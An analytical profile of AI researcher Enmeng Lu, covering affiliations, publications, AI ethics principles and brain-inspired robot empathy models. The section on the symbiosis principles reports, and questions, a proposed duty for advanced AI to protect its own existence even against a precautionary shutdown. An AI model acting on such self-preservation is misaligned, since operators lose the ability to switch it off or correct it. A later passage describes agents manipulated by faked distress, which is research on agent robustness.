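# Enmeng Lu: career and co-authored work on AI ethics, governance and robotics

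## Lu's career, posts and collaborators

Enmeng Lu is an AI researcher in Beijing. Lu's recorded job title is research engineer at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a state research institute, in a laboratory founded by the AI scientist Yi Zeng. Lu's co-authored work includes comparisons of AI principles (published statements of the values that AI should respect), models that let robots perceive their own bodies, and the AGILE Index, which scores countries on AI governance.

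Much of the interest in this work comes from the group's standing. *Professor Yi Zeng*, a profile from the British responsible AI research programme RAI UK, lists him as a member of the United Nations High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an expert at UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and co-chair of an AI committee at the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Lu is named directly after Zeng on most of their joint policy papers. Lu also has a record in laboratory robotics, which few policy authors have.

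### From robotics to AI ethics

Lu's only substantial career account is in *Meet the authors* (2023), by Zhao, Lu and Zeng, an interview in the journal *Patterns*. Lu began with robotics and the design of embedded systems, the small computers inside a machine that control it. Lu then became interested in AI as a way to give robots better "brains", and later in how more capable robots could live safely and ethically alongside people. Lu gave no dates, employers or universities for these stages. By 2023, the aim was to build robots that are "both more 'self-aware' and more 'empathetic towards others'".

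Lu said science-fiction films helped inspire the career, though real robotics turned out to be quite unlike them. As a student, Lu watched *Artificial Intelligence* and *Bicentennial Man*, saw humans and robots living together in harmony, and wanted to help bring that future about. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot*, robots slip out of human control, which made Lu wonder how to keep encounters between humans and robots safe. Zeng said in the interview that a scene in *Artificial Intelligence* about building robots that can love turned him towards brain-inspired AI in college.

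Lu also named a scene in *Big Hero 6* as one of the starting points for the group's robot model of the rubber hand illusion (the feeling that a fake or displaced hand is one's own). In the scene, the inflatable healthcare robot Baymax measures itself carefully before squeezing past a table but still knocks the books off. For Lu, this illustrates why a robot needs a sense of its own body, especially when the body changes shape. The interview accompanied the paper on that model, which probably explains why Lu's story leads so neatly to it.

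When asked how ethics relates to this research, Lu listed three requirements in order: humans must be able to control a robot, the robot must behave safely and ethically towards them, and lastly it must make moral judgements of its own. Lu argued that body perception is the basis for all of this, because the robot needs some representation of its body and of what harm to a body means.

Lu's publications only partly fit this account. Lu recalled starting with robotics and embedded systems, but the earliest paper in the computer-science bibliographies, from 2018, compares sets of AI principles, and the first related to robotics followed in 2020. Any earlier work in those fields may have been study or engineering that produced no papers.

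### Institutions and posts

Lu's affiliations are hard to follow because Zeng runs several overlapping organisations, two of them inside CASIA. The Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab, also called the BrainCog Lab, dates from June 2013 and aims to develop general AI that draws on natural evolution and human intelligence. Its software platform, BrainCog, provides spiking neural networks for building brain-inspired AI and simulating animal brains. The units in these networks communicate by discrete pulses, as biological neurons do. Lu is sixth of the 19 authors on the paper that describes BrainCog.

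CASIA also hosts the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which plans to compare ethical principles from around the world, develop governance platforms and build technical models of ethical AI. Lu has published on comparing principles and on technical models. Zeng separately founded the Center for Long-term AI to study AI's long-term and societal challenges. He is also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Superalignment means aligning AI systems with human values even when they are more capable than their human overseers.

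These bodies often publish together. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, by Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), names the Center for Long-term AI, Beijing-AISI, the Key Laboratory and the CASIA ethics centre on its title page. Zeng heads all four, so they are not independent endorsers.

The *Patterns* interview introduces Lu as a research engineer, Yuxuan Zhao as an associate professor and Zeng as professor and lab director. The undated *Team* page of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance also gives Lu's title as research engineer, at CASIA, and lists Lu first among the research fellows. The interview lists five affiliations for the three authors jointly, so it does not show which of them were Lu's in 2023. Two of the five, a brain-science centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the School of Future Technology at the academy's university,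 match positions listed on Zeng's page, BrainCog Lab's *Yi Zeng*.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for AI models that appeared in February 2026, lists each author's affiliations more exactly than the earlier byline. Lu's are Beijing-AISI, the Key Laboratory and "Long-term AI", evidently the Center for Long-term AI. Lu is not listed under the BrainCog Lab at CASIA, although 18 of the 21 authors are. This is weak evidence that Lu had left CASIA, because authors choose which affiliations to print, and Jinyu Fan, whom the ethics centre's staff page also describes as a CASIA research engineer, has the same three affiliations as Lu.

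Zeng's own affiliation changed during the following months. In November 2025, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) listed him at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing-AISI. The conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) listed him at Beijing-AISI and the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University of China. Lu appears second, after Zeng, in the 2026 report's writing group, under a joint heading for Renmin and Beijing-AISI. The heading covers five people and does not match them to institutions. Lu may have moved to Renmin with Zeng, or may belong only to Beijing-AISI, the only institution common to both 2026 documents. The best choice for Lu's current affiliation is Beijing-AISI, with the CASIA title dated to 2023.

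Public profiles of Lu don't give degrees, universities, a date of arrival at CASIA or the name in Chinese characters. (The 2026 report prints the name surname first, as Lu Enmeng, which helps with searches.) By contrast, the BrainCog Lab staff profile of Lu's colleague Yuwei Wang lists a first degree in statistics with a second in finance from Shandong University, then a master's at CASIA under Zeng in 2017. Another colleague, Yuxuan Zhao, described moving from pharmaceutical engineering to a doctorate in electronics and information in the *Patterns* interview. Lu answered the same open question about background with only research interests, which doesn't indicate anything about Lu's education.

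### The publication record

The *Enmeng Lu* page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, listed 25 records on 3 February 2026. Five works appear twice, once as a preprint (a version that authors post before or without journal review) and once in a journal or conference volume. They are the 2018 comparison of AI principles, the BrainCog paper, the rubber hand model, a platform called STREAM for training ethical AI, and a method for generating robot actions. The records therefore cover 20 distinct works, including the *Patterns* interview.

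A second bibliography site, CSAuthors, lists at least 21 papers on its page *Enmeng Lu*. The two totals agree if the rubber hand paper is counted once, because CSAuthors lists its preprint and journal versions separately under their different titles. Both bibliographies omit the World Internet Conference report and *ForesightSafety Bench*, and databases of this kind tend to miss policy documents.

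The 20 works, sorted roughly by title, include six on principles and governance, five on alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour accord with human values), eight on brain-inspired AI and robotics, and one interview. The work on principles and governance came first, in 2018 and 2019. Brain-inspired models dominate from 2020 to 2023, and all three subjects appear in 2024 and 2025. Lu continued to publish on robotics alongside ethics, co-authoring a paper on how robots generate movements as late as February 2025.

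Zeng is a co-author on all 25 records, as first author on 12, last on 11 and second on two. Lu is never first author, but is second on 12 records, which represent nine distinct works, and last on four, all from 2020 to 2022. On the other nine, Lu is listed between third and seventh.

Six other collaborators stand out, either for how many records they share with Lu or for their part in the policy work. The counts below come from dblp.

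| Collaborator | Shared records | Distinct works | Main work shared with Lu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yinqian Sun | 9 | 7 | Robot action generation; altruistic AI agents |
| Feifei Zhao | 8 | 7 | Empathy, altruism and alignment |
| Yuwei Wang | 8 | 6 | Platforms and data for teaching AI human values |
| Yuxuan Zhao | 7 | 5 | Robot self-perception; theory of mind |
| Cunqing Huangfu | 4 | 3 | Comparison of AI principles; AGILE Index |
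| Kang Sun | 4 | 4 | Statements of principle; AGILE Index |

Counts of shared records overstate some of these ties. The two BrainCog records add two to the total of nearly everyone in the laboratory, and a 2024 overview of the lab's programme has 20 authors. Qian Zhang, Dongcheng Zhao and Zizhe Ruan each share six records with Lu, more than Huangfu or Kang Sun, but such large papers make up much of the total for Zhang and Dongcheng Zhao. The counts understate the importance of Huangfu and Kang Sun, who recur as co-authors on the policy side. Huangfu was the third author, with Zeng and Lu, of the 2018 comparison of principles, and contributed to both editions of the AGILE Index. According to the BrainCog Lab profile *Cunqing Huangfu*, Huangfu builds knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts that software extracts from text, and applies them to neuroscience and AI governance. Kang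 Sun wrote two short statements of principle with Zeng and Lu, one in 2021 on brain-computer interfaces and another in 2025 on symbiosis between natural life and "living" AI.

Lu's technical partnerships are more specialised. Yuxuan Zhao and Lu worked on the rubber hand model and on an earlier model of theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or perceives. Lu and Feifei Zhao worked on agents that help others at some disadvantage to themselves. Yinqian Sun also joined that work, and co-wrote with Lu the papers on generating robot actions and a 2019 paper on facial recognition. Yuwei Wang has worked with Lu on both technical and policy projects, including STREAM, a collection of Chinese value rules for training language models, and the first AGILE Index.

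### What author order can show

In most of computer science, the first author did the largest share of the work and the last author leads the group, while the order of the other names follows no firm rule. These conventions are not binding, and a director may be listed first on an institutional report more for being responsible for it than for drafting it.

Lu's place in the author order varies with the subject. Zeng is first author on all six policy works, and Lu is second on five. Among the eight works on brain-inspired AI and robotics, Lu is second only once, behind Yuxuan Zhao on the rubber hand model. If the order reflects effort at all, Lu had a larger role in the policy work than in the laboratory work, which one would not expect from the title of research engineer.

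The AGILE Index gives the best test of whether the order of authors means anything. The first edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), lists Xin Guan third and Xiaoyang Guo fourteenth. The second lists Guo third and Guan twelfth. Someone evidently rearranged the list between editions, most likely to reflect who had done what, but Lu stayed second. This suggests that Lu had a large and continuing role in the index, though it does not show whether Lu designed the indicators, collected the data, wrote the text or managed the project.

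The absence of any first authorship may mean that Lu has not yet led a research paper from start to finish. It may equally reflect the job, since research engineers often build the systems and datasets on which other people's papers depend. Notes on individual contributions would help to decide, and some bylines carry a little of that information. *ForesightSafety Bench* marks Haibo Tong and Feifei Zhao as equal first authors, and Zhao and Zeng as corresponding authors. Lu is twelfth of the 21 authors, with no mark beyond the three affiliations.

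## Comparing and drafting AI ethics principles

Lu's earliest listed paper, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), compares lists of principles that companies, governments and professional bodies had published for AI. It credits Lu and Huangfu with equal contributions, so Lu's place ahead of Huangfu in the byline does not mean Lu did more of the work. Within months of posting the paper, Zeng and Lu were helping to write a list of AI principles.

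### Counting words in 27 documents

Zeng and colleagues wanted to find which topics these lists shared and which were specific to one organisation. They included only general principles listed item by item, leaving out technical standards and older rules for robots. This gave them 27 documents, with 13 from academic, non-profit and non-governmental bodies, four from governments and ten from industry. They kept mainly the titles of the principles, with some explanatory text where a title was unclear alone.

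They then settled on ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and advanced AI. The last covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across all cognitive abilities, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. They chose keywords for each topic by hand, such as "personal information", "data protection" and "notice and consent" for privacy.

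Two documents may express one idea in different words, so the authors widened their lists with word2vec. This method gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. The vectors came from Google, which had trained them on news text. For two words with vectors u and v, the measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

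A value near 1 means the words tend to occur in similar contexts. The authors ranked candidate words by this score and cut the list at the first word that clearly departed from the keyword's meaning. For "fairness", this added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". A document's topic coverage is the percentage of the ten topics it mentions, and a single matching word counts as a mention.

Only one of the 27 documents covered all ten topics. Zeng and colleagues also ranked the documents by keywords, and eight of the top ten for keywords were also in the top ten for topics. The principles of the German software company SAP came 10th for keywords but joint 14th for topics, because they dealt at length with collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety but apparently left out sharing, accountability and advanced AI. The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles covered eight topics, which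 put them joint 7th, but went into little detail and came 16th for keywords. Zeng and colleagues warned that low coverage may reflect a choice of emphasis rather than neglect.

They also compared the three groups and found that companies wrote more about collaboration and less about security and privacy. They suggested that companies avoid security and privacy because these subjects are sensitive for them, which is plausible, but word counts can't establish it. Governments wrote more about security and mentioned accountability significantly less than the academic and non-profit group did.

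### What the counts miss

The comparison between groups is the weakest part of the paper. Two of the four government documents come from the same Japanese ministry. Ten topics and three groups allow 30 pairwise tests, so one or two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and the paper describes no correction for this. The groups also overlap in substance, since the academic and non-profit group includes the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded, and the Information Technology Industry Council, their trade association.

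The sample also provides little evidence about values that China shares with other countries. Its only Chinese entry is the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. Zeng led their drafting, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a German think tank on China.

A more basic difficulty is that counting mentions of a subject doesn't show what the writer thought about it. Zeng and colleagues gave examples of this themselves. "Race" means an arms race in one document and ethnicity in another. "Self-improvement" can refer to a danger from AI systems or a duty of researchers. The purpose of transparency is to let people check decisions for fairness in some documents, and to let engineers trace failures in others.

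The authors also read the documents and found outright differences, even between two that could score well on the same topics. The engineering body IEEE wanted AI always to remain subordinate to human judgement, without rights equal to human rights. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence allowed that an AI which followed the society's guidelines might become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

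Reading by hand solves only part of this problem. A human coder will not confuse the two senses of "race", but documents that share a theme may still implement it differently. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found such differences when they manually coded 36 documents, in a study summarised in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Fairness appeared in all of the documents, privacy and accountability in 97% each, and human control of technology in 69%.

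Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, drew a much stronger conclusion from the online database that grew out of the 2018 paper. The database would have held at least 76 proposals in October 2020 if it matched the worldwide count in Zeng (2020), *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, and it held more than 100 by 2025. Younas saw "deep ethical convergence" in themes such as fairness, privacy and accountability, but derived those themes from the project's own keywords, so their recurrence is not surprising. Younas also accepted that fairness may mean equity in Western rights-based ethics, social harmony in Confucian thought and divine justice in Islamic jurisprudence. The proposals therefore agree on which questions matter, but not necessarily on the answers. Younas is also not a fully independent reader, since dblp lists Younas as a co-author, with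 Zeng and Lu, of both editions of the AGILE Index.

Zeng and colleagues argued that no set of principles is complete, so nobody should simply adopt one, and that a comprehensive framework should link them so that each makes up for what others lack. They did not claim that the documents agreed. Their website, also called Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, lets users search the documents by keyword or look for similar passages. An organisation that has never considered superintelligence can use it to see how others treat the subject. Linking is less useful where documents contradict each other. Someone still has to choose between the positions of IEEE and the Japanese society, for example, and the paper offers no procedure for choosing.

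The paper ends with three recommendations: more attention to safety in academia and industry, long-term planning for advanced AI, and a move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" principles that treat humans and future AI alike as "cognitive living systems". The call for long-term planning follows from the counts, because most of the documents did not mention advanced AI. The call for harmony matches the outlook of Zeng's own principles rather than following from the counts, and it reappears in Zeng and Lu's later work.

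### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by China's science ministry and Beijing's city government, released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. Zeng's publication page at BrainCog names Zeng as lead author, "with participation from Enmeng Lu". Lu's biography in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) describes Lu as one of the main contributors to the Beijing AI Principles and to four later documents, on children, biodiversity, climate and brain-computer interfaces. The BrainCog entry for the climate principles names seven contributors before an "etc.", and Lu is not among them.

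The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* contain 15 items. Seven concern research and development. Under these, AI should do good, serve humanity and respect privacy, dignity and freedom, and developers should control risks, reduce bias and share the benefits. Three concern use, including informed consent and a way for people to withdraw their data when something unexpected happens. The remaining five concern governance, including international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and caution about applications that could greatly affect employment.

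The last item, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and calls for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu had found this missing from most other lists. But the item makes no institution responsible and does not describe a level of risk at which development should stop.

The Beijing text covers all ten topics from the 2018 study, which is creditable for a short document. But a brief mention is enough for a topic to count as covered. Fairness, for example, is covered by a request to make systems "as fair as possible".

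*Beijing AI principles* (2019), a commentary from TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, found more substance in the Beijing document than in the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had issued days earlier. It credited the document with separating research, use and governance and with acknowledging the risks of AGI. But it criticized the lack of concrete steps and found the principles hard to take seriously given China's surveillance of ethnic minorities.

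MERICS made the second criticism in more detail. It found a gap between principles and practice in many countries, but an especially wide one in China, where the party puts political security above individual rights. TechNode reported that Alibaba was among the companies that endorsed the Beijing principles, and MERICS reported that the company had developed facial recognition software able to pick out Uighurs. The principles call for less discrimination but contain no clause on policing or state surveillance, so it is unclear what an endorser would have to stop doing. MERICS still saw a genuine wish among Chinese scholars to make AI beneficial, and did not dismiss the drafters as a front for the state.

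Zeng's 2019 statements only partly answer these criticisms. He told Xinhua that the principles showed a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society" (*Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, 2019). When the national AI principles came out that June, China Daily quoted him as saying that educating developers and the public was the key to implementing them. Neither remark deals with surveillance. The Beijing principles partly answer the charge of vagueness, since one item calls for more specific guidelines for particular fields. Zeng and Lu later wrote several such guidelines.

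### Facial recognition and brain-computer interfaces

Four months after the Beijing principles, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2019) examined facial recognition, which was already in wide use, in *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond*. They listed benefits such as finding missing children and identifying fugitives, then discussed problems with privacy, security, accuracy, bias and freedom. Much of their evidence came from Britain and the United States. Of 2,470 matches by a South Wales Police system, 2,297 (about 93%) were false. For London's Metropolitan Police, only eight of 42 matches were correct. These error rates are shares of alerts, so they matter to anyone the police stop because of one, but the share of all scanned faces that the system misidentified would be far smaller.

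Zeng and colleagues' firmest judgement was that emotion recognition in classrooms "should not be supported". In China, one university had reportedly introduced facial recognition to track attendance and behaviour, and a product demonstration by the company Megvii, which counted how often pupils raised their hands, had caused an outcry online. The researchers argued that points on a face cannot reveal complex emotions, that teachers would attend to statistics instead of pupils, and that pupils would learn to act for the camera. They also cited Confucius's rule against doing to others what one does not want done to oneself.

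They also warned that rules limited to facial recognition would miss similar risks in other biometric systems. In one study, software could tell people from East Asia and South America apart by their walk with about 80% accuracy. The authors treated this as a risk of algorithmic bias and did not discuss deliberate ethnic profiling by the authorities, which was TechNode and MERICS's main accusation against Chinese practice.

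Their six recommendations are technical: more accurate models, more secure data, smaller differences in accuracy between groups, workable consent and withdrawal, learning methods that protect privacy, and ethical review throughout a system's life. The recommendation on withdrawal makes a Beijing principle more concrete. Deleting a person's photograph from a database is easy, they noted, but the trained model retains what it learned from it, and developers need an efficient way to remove that too.

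In March 2020, the pandemic prompted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to follow up with its *Facial Recognition and Public Health Management Survey*, which invited the public to comment on facial recognition in daily life and in health emergencies. The academy ran it with the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance and Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University. BrainCog credits the resulting item in a survey series to Zeng, Lu, Kang Sun and Samuel Curtis. The survey used an open online form, a format that attracts people who already care about the subject, so the answers could show the range of concerns better than how common each was.

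The 2021 *Declaration on the ethics of brain-computer interfaces and augment intelligence*, by Zeng, Sun and Lu, covers devices that link a brain to a computer, from surgical implants for patients to headsets for consumers. A summary by Kaushik (2022) under the same title lists 12 recommendations. Several carry over from the Beijing principles, including privacy, fairness and consent that users can revoke. Others are specific to the brain: developers should watch for changes in a user's sense of self and responsibility, and users must not blame a device to escape their own responsibilities.

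Two of the recommendations raise difficulties. One is that the devices should not replace human decisions until they have been shown to keep risks below the human level. This might permit replacement afterwards, although the same item includes respect for human autonomy. The other prohibits uses that undermine "social stability", trust, justice or peace. MERICS read similar language in the government's AI principles as placing collective wellbeing, as the party defines it, above individual freedom, and the declaration could be read the same way.

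Official guidance followed in February 2024, according to *China's new ethical guidelines for the use of brain–computer interfaces* (Poo, 2024). Like the declaration, the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* urge moderation and warn that enhancing healthy people could widen inequality. The resemblance is not evidence of influence, since Poo traces the guidelines to the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki on research with human subjects.

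### Principles for "living" AI

The symbiosis principles take up the 2018 idea of humans and AI as living systems together. Zeng, Lu and Sun released a version in January 2023, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published the article in a 2025 issue. The 2023 version describes a future society in which humans live alongside AGI, superintelligence, humans with technological enhancements and "digital humans" (software copies of people). It has 11 principles for advanced AI, six for humans and five for both.

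Many of the duties come in pairs, though the two sides are not always equal.

| Subject | What AGI and superintelligence should do | What humans should do |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Protect their own existence, unless this endangers others or a court rules against them | Leave AI's survival as a group alone, except under extreme existential risk |
| Privacy | Use private human information only with explicit consent | Respect AI's privacy while human safety is not at stake |
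| Prejudice | Correct their misunderstandings of humans | Avoid discrimination against more intelligent beings |
| Law | Comply with human law | Write new laws for a society with AI members |

Advanced AI should also match or exceed humans in empathy and altruism, and must not harm people or stand by while they come to harm. The rule against harm and the duty of self-protection closely resemble Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Humans and AI should both protect the environment, build trust and help write the society's laws.

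Zeng, Lu and Sun's whole scheme depends on defining present-day AI as "inanimate" and more advanced AI as alive ("AGI and Superintelligence have life"). Yet they define AGI purely by its abilities and do not explain why greater ability should make a machine alive. Consciousness does not explain this either, because they list it separately as something that designers should gradually achieve. A reader could therefore accept every prediction about AI's abilities and still reject the duties towards it.

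The authors also expect superintelligence to surpass humans in empathy and altruism, because they think it will surpass humans in every cognitive function. But a system might understand human feelings perfectly and still have no wish to help. The principles partly allow for this, since they call for developers to build in altruism and also require legal constraints.

The provisions on survival would have the largest practical consequences. If an operator wanted to switch off an advanced system as a precaution, before anyone could prove it was dangerous, the system would have a duty to protect itself unless its survival endangered others or a legal decision had gone against it. Humans could act against AGI and superintelligence as whole groups only if human existence were under extreme threat, and the text does not specify who would judge that. The 2019 Beijing principles, by contrast, simply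 called for AI research to serve humanity.

Zeng went further in the slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, which cite the symbiosis article, and argued that aligning AI with human values is not enough because human values must also adapt. The group developed this idea in its 2025 paper on superalignment. In *A human-centred approach to symbiotic AI*, Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi (2024) also use the term "symbiosis", but they question applying biological categories to AI and want symbiosis to restore human-centredness in AI governance. The disagreement matters most when human and machine interests conflict. Zeng, Lu and Sun propose that the parties reconcile their interests through empathy and altruism, but give no rule for when that fails.

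## Robots that model their own bodies and respond to others' distress

The symbiosis principles require advanced AI to match or exceed humans in empathy but include no method for building such empathy. Lu's laboratory work is a small-scale attempt to build it. In the 2023 interview by Zhao and colleagues, Lu put human control ahead of safe interaction and moral judgement, and treated body perception as the basis for all three.

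Lu argued that a robot must predict which of its movements could hurt people in order to avoid hurting them, and that this requires it to distinguish its own body from other people and its surroundings. Understanding harm to itself would also let the robot recognise harm to someone else and respond with empathy. Lu wants robots to represent bodies and harm in a human-like way.

Basic physical safety doesn't require a robot to model its own body or respond to others' distress. Some industrial robots have no concept of harm but stop when a sensor registers contact. Lu's argument is more persuasive for robots that have to notice another's injury and help.

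### The rubber hand model

In the classic rubber hand experiment, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand at the same time. In *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion* (2023), Zhao, Lu and Zeng used a version that Fang and colleagues had tried on macaques and humans. It relies on a conflict between the hand's seen and felt positions instead of touch, so the robot needs no touch sensors.

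The model is a three-layer network whose parts stand for areas of the brain. One part carries the felt angle of the hand and another carries the seen angle. Both feed an area that merges them, named after the temporo-parietal junction. A final area, named after the anterior insula, receives the merged signal and the two original ones, and its most active unit gives the robot's estimate. Each unit responds most strongly to one angle and more weakly to neighbouring angles. The paper describes the model as a spiking neural network, although its equations track firing rates rather than individual pulses.

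The robot trains the model without supervision by moving its hand at random and watching it. Only the direct connections from the felt and seen angles to the final area can learn, and they change according to the relative timing of activity at either end. Both sets start out excitatory and become inhibitory, with vision inhibited more strongly. The researchers fixed the other connections in advance.

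They ran the physical test on an iCub humanoid robot. A tablet hid the robot's hand and displayed a camera image of it, turned by a chosen angle. The robot then pointed at a target, and the angle between the target and its real hand showed how far its estimate had shifted.

| Angle between seen and real hand | Shift in the robot's estimate | Remaining distance from the seen hand |
|---|---|---|
| 12° | 12° | 0° |
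| 30° | 24° | 6° |
| 45° | 0° | 45° |

At 12 degrees the robot relied entirely on the image, and at 45 degrees it did not use the image. The paper describes the felt position as dominant at 30 degrees, but the robot's estimate was still much closer to the seen position.

The network produces this pattern without an explicit rule for rejecting false images. When the two angles are close, their signals overlap and the merging area produces a single estimate. Vision influences that estimate more because the felt signal is already fading when the camera registers the movement. When the angles are far apart, the signals form two separate peaks, and the felt position determines the result because the final area inhibits vision more strongly.

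The iCub performed only this test. The other five illusion experiments and the experiment that disabled parts of the model took place in simulation. The illusion occurred over a wider range of angles when the sense of the felt position was less precise. A hand that merely resembled the robot's own weakened the illusion, while a completely different hand or a delay of 500 milliseconds abolished it. Each of the last two illusion experiments supplied only one kind of signal. Units in the final area fired when the robot moved its hand without seeing it, but not when it saw a hand move while its own was still. Disabling the merging area removed the illusion, and disabling the final area left the robot relying mainly on vision at most angles.

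These results are good evidence that a fairly simple network can reproduce the illusion's main features. The model matches the brain less closely, because Fang and colleagues recorded neurons in the premotor cortex of monkeys, whereas Zhao, Lu and Zeng found similar activity in the parts of their model named after the temporo-parietal junction and the insula.

When the paper says that the robot "concludes" that a hand is its own, the evidence is which units fire or where the robot points. The experiment does not test whether the robot experiences owning a hand, so it does not support the much larger claim that the robot is self-aware. It fits better with building embodied models to test hypotheses about the human self, a use of robots that Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues describe in an abstract reproduced in delle Cave's *Robots Help Unlock the Mystery of Human Sense of Self*.

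The experiment is also far from showing that the robot is safe, since it did not have to avoid a collision or respond to a person. The illusion is an error about where the hand is. A robot that misjudged the position of its hand by 12 degrees while working beside someone could hit them, and the model is most prone to small errors like this.

According to the preprint's contribution statement, Lu worked on the software and validation with Zhao, and wrote the first draft with Zhao and Zeng. Zhao and Zeng conceived the study, and Zhao alone is credited with the method, formal analysis and investigation. This division of work fits Lu's title of research engineer.

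### From false beliefs to artificial pain

According to the interview, the rubber hand model is part of a larger plan for a robot "self", which also has a social part. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had already modelled some of the social part in *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*. They adapted tests that psychologists use to find out whether infants understand that other people can hold false beliefs. In one test, a puppet removes an object while an actor is blindfolded. An observer who understands that the actor did not see this will expect the actor to look for the object in its old place.

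The humanoid robot learned from its own experience that a blindfold blocks the view, and used this to infer what another robot could have seen. When the two viewpoints conflicted, part of the network suppressed the robot's own. The robot passed the tests. In *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022), which Lu also co-authored, an agent in a grid world used the same ability to detect mistaken beliefs that put others at risk, and intervened to help.

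To give an agent a reason to care about others, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, modelled affective empathy, in which one individual's emotional state directly produces a matching state in another. They began with an artificial form of pain, based on how far the body's condition departs from what the agent expects. In simplified form, the quantity is

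F = ½(s − g(φ))² + ½(φ − μ)²

Here φ is the agent's estimate of its body state, g(φ) is the sensation it predicts from that estimate, s is the actual sensation, and μ is the body state it expects from prior knowledge. Damage should make F rise because the body no longer behaves as predicted.

A second network links this pain to its outward signs. An agent shows distress and perceives its own display at nearly the same time, which strengthens the connections between the two. When it later perceives the same display in another agent, the signal travels back through those connections and activates its own pain units. Some other units respond only to the agent's own actions, which lets the agent tell its own distress from another's. Feng and colleagues used the combined model in a grid-world task where agents rescue companions.

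This work comes closest to Lu's argument that a robot should understand harm to others through its own body. But prediction error is only a rough measure of harm. The tablet in the rubber hand experiment would create a mismatch between predicted and actual sensation even though the robot's hand was undamaged, and a robot could suffer damage that its sensors don't register.

### Two experiments on altruism

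*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which one agent loses points if it helps another. Agent A earns 10 points for reaching its own goal and loses one for every step. Agent B wanders through a dangerous area and turns from green to red when in distress. Agent A can relieve B by going to another square, but the detour takes extra steps.

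Seeing the color red activates A's own negative-emotion units, which suppress the simulated dopamine that drives its learning. Helping B removes the negative emotion and raises dopamine, and A learns from the sum of this empathy reward and its ordinary task reward. The researchers varied the strength of empathy by inhibiting some of the emotion units. When those units fired at 95% of the full rate, A helped in every episode once training had settled. At 70% it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, and at 10% it never helped.

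Lu and co-authors point out that people with more empathy also show stronger altruistic tendencies. In their model, however, the empathy setting determines how much reward the agent gets for helping, so the correlation is largely built in. They also adopted a principle that the agent must never be indifferent to others in distress, and gave the empathy reward enough weight to enforce it. The agent learned when and how to help, but its designers decided that helping would take priority.

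A second task had three agents and ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gave every agent 6 points but took 4 from the one that cleared it, so each agent did best if another cleared it. Zhao and colleagues compared their model with four alternatives: DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method; Empathic DQN, which also estimates how the agent would fare in another's position; a method that penalises unequal rewards; and one that shares rewards among the agents. Their agents cleared about 8.5 drifts on average, compared with 4.3, 4.6, 6.2 and 6.7 for the alternatives.

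That is a clear lead, but the task requires little sacrifice, because an agent that clears a drift still gains 2 points overall. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of empathy. With empathy switched off, the new model cleared only 0.3 drifts, far fewer than ordinary DQN, so the two systems must differ in other ways.

The test with a deceptive agent is more informative about safety. In this test, agent B faked distress half the time when it was safe. Over ten trials, A helped B 124 times when the distress was real and 63 times when it was fake, and reached its own goal in only four trials. The researchers then had A check B's surroundings as well as its colour, which eliminated the false rescues. They acknowledged that this worked because the deception was crude. Anyone who can imitate distress can manipulate an agent that puts relieving it first, and a person can imitate distress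 in many more ways than by changing colour.

The researchers also tried the model on two small Nao humanoid robots. When a person bent one robot's arm, the other called out "Stop it!" The researchers had fed the first robot's joint signals straight into the second's perception network, so the demonstration shows that shared body signals can trigger a response. It does not test whether a robot can recognise another's pain by sight, which is harder.

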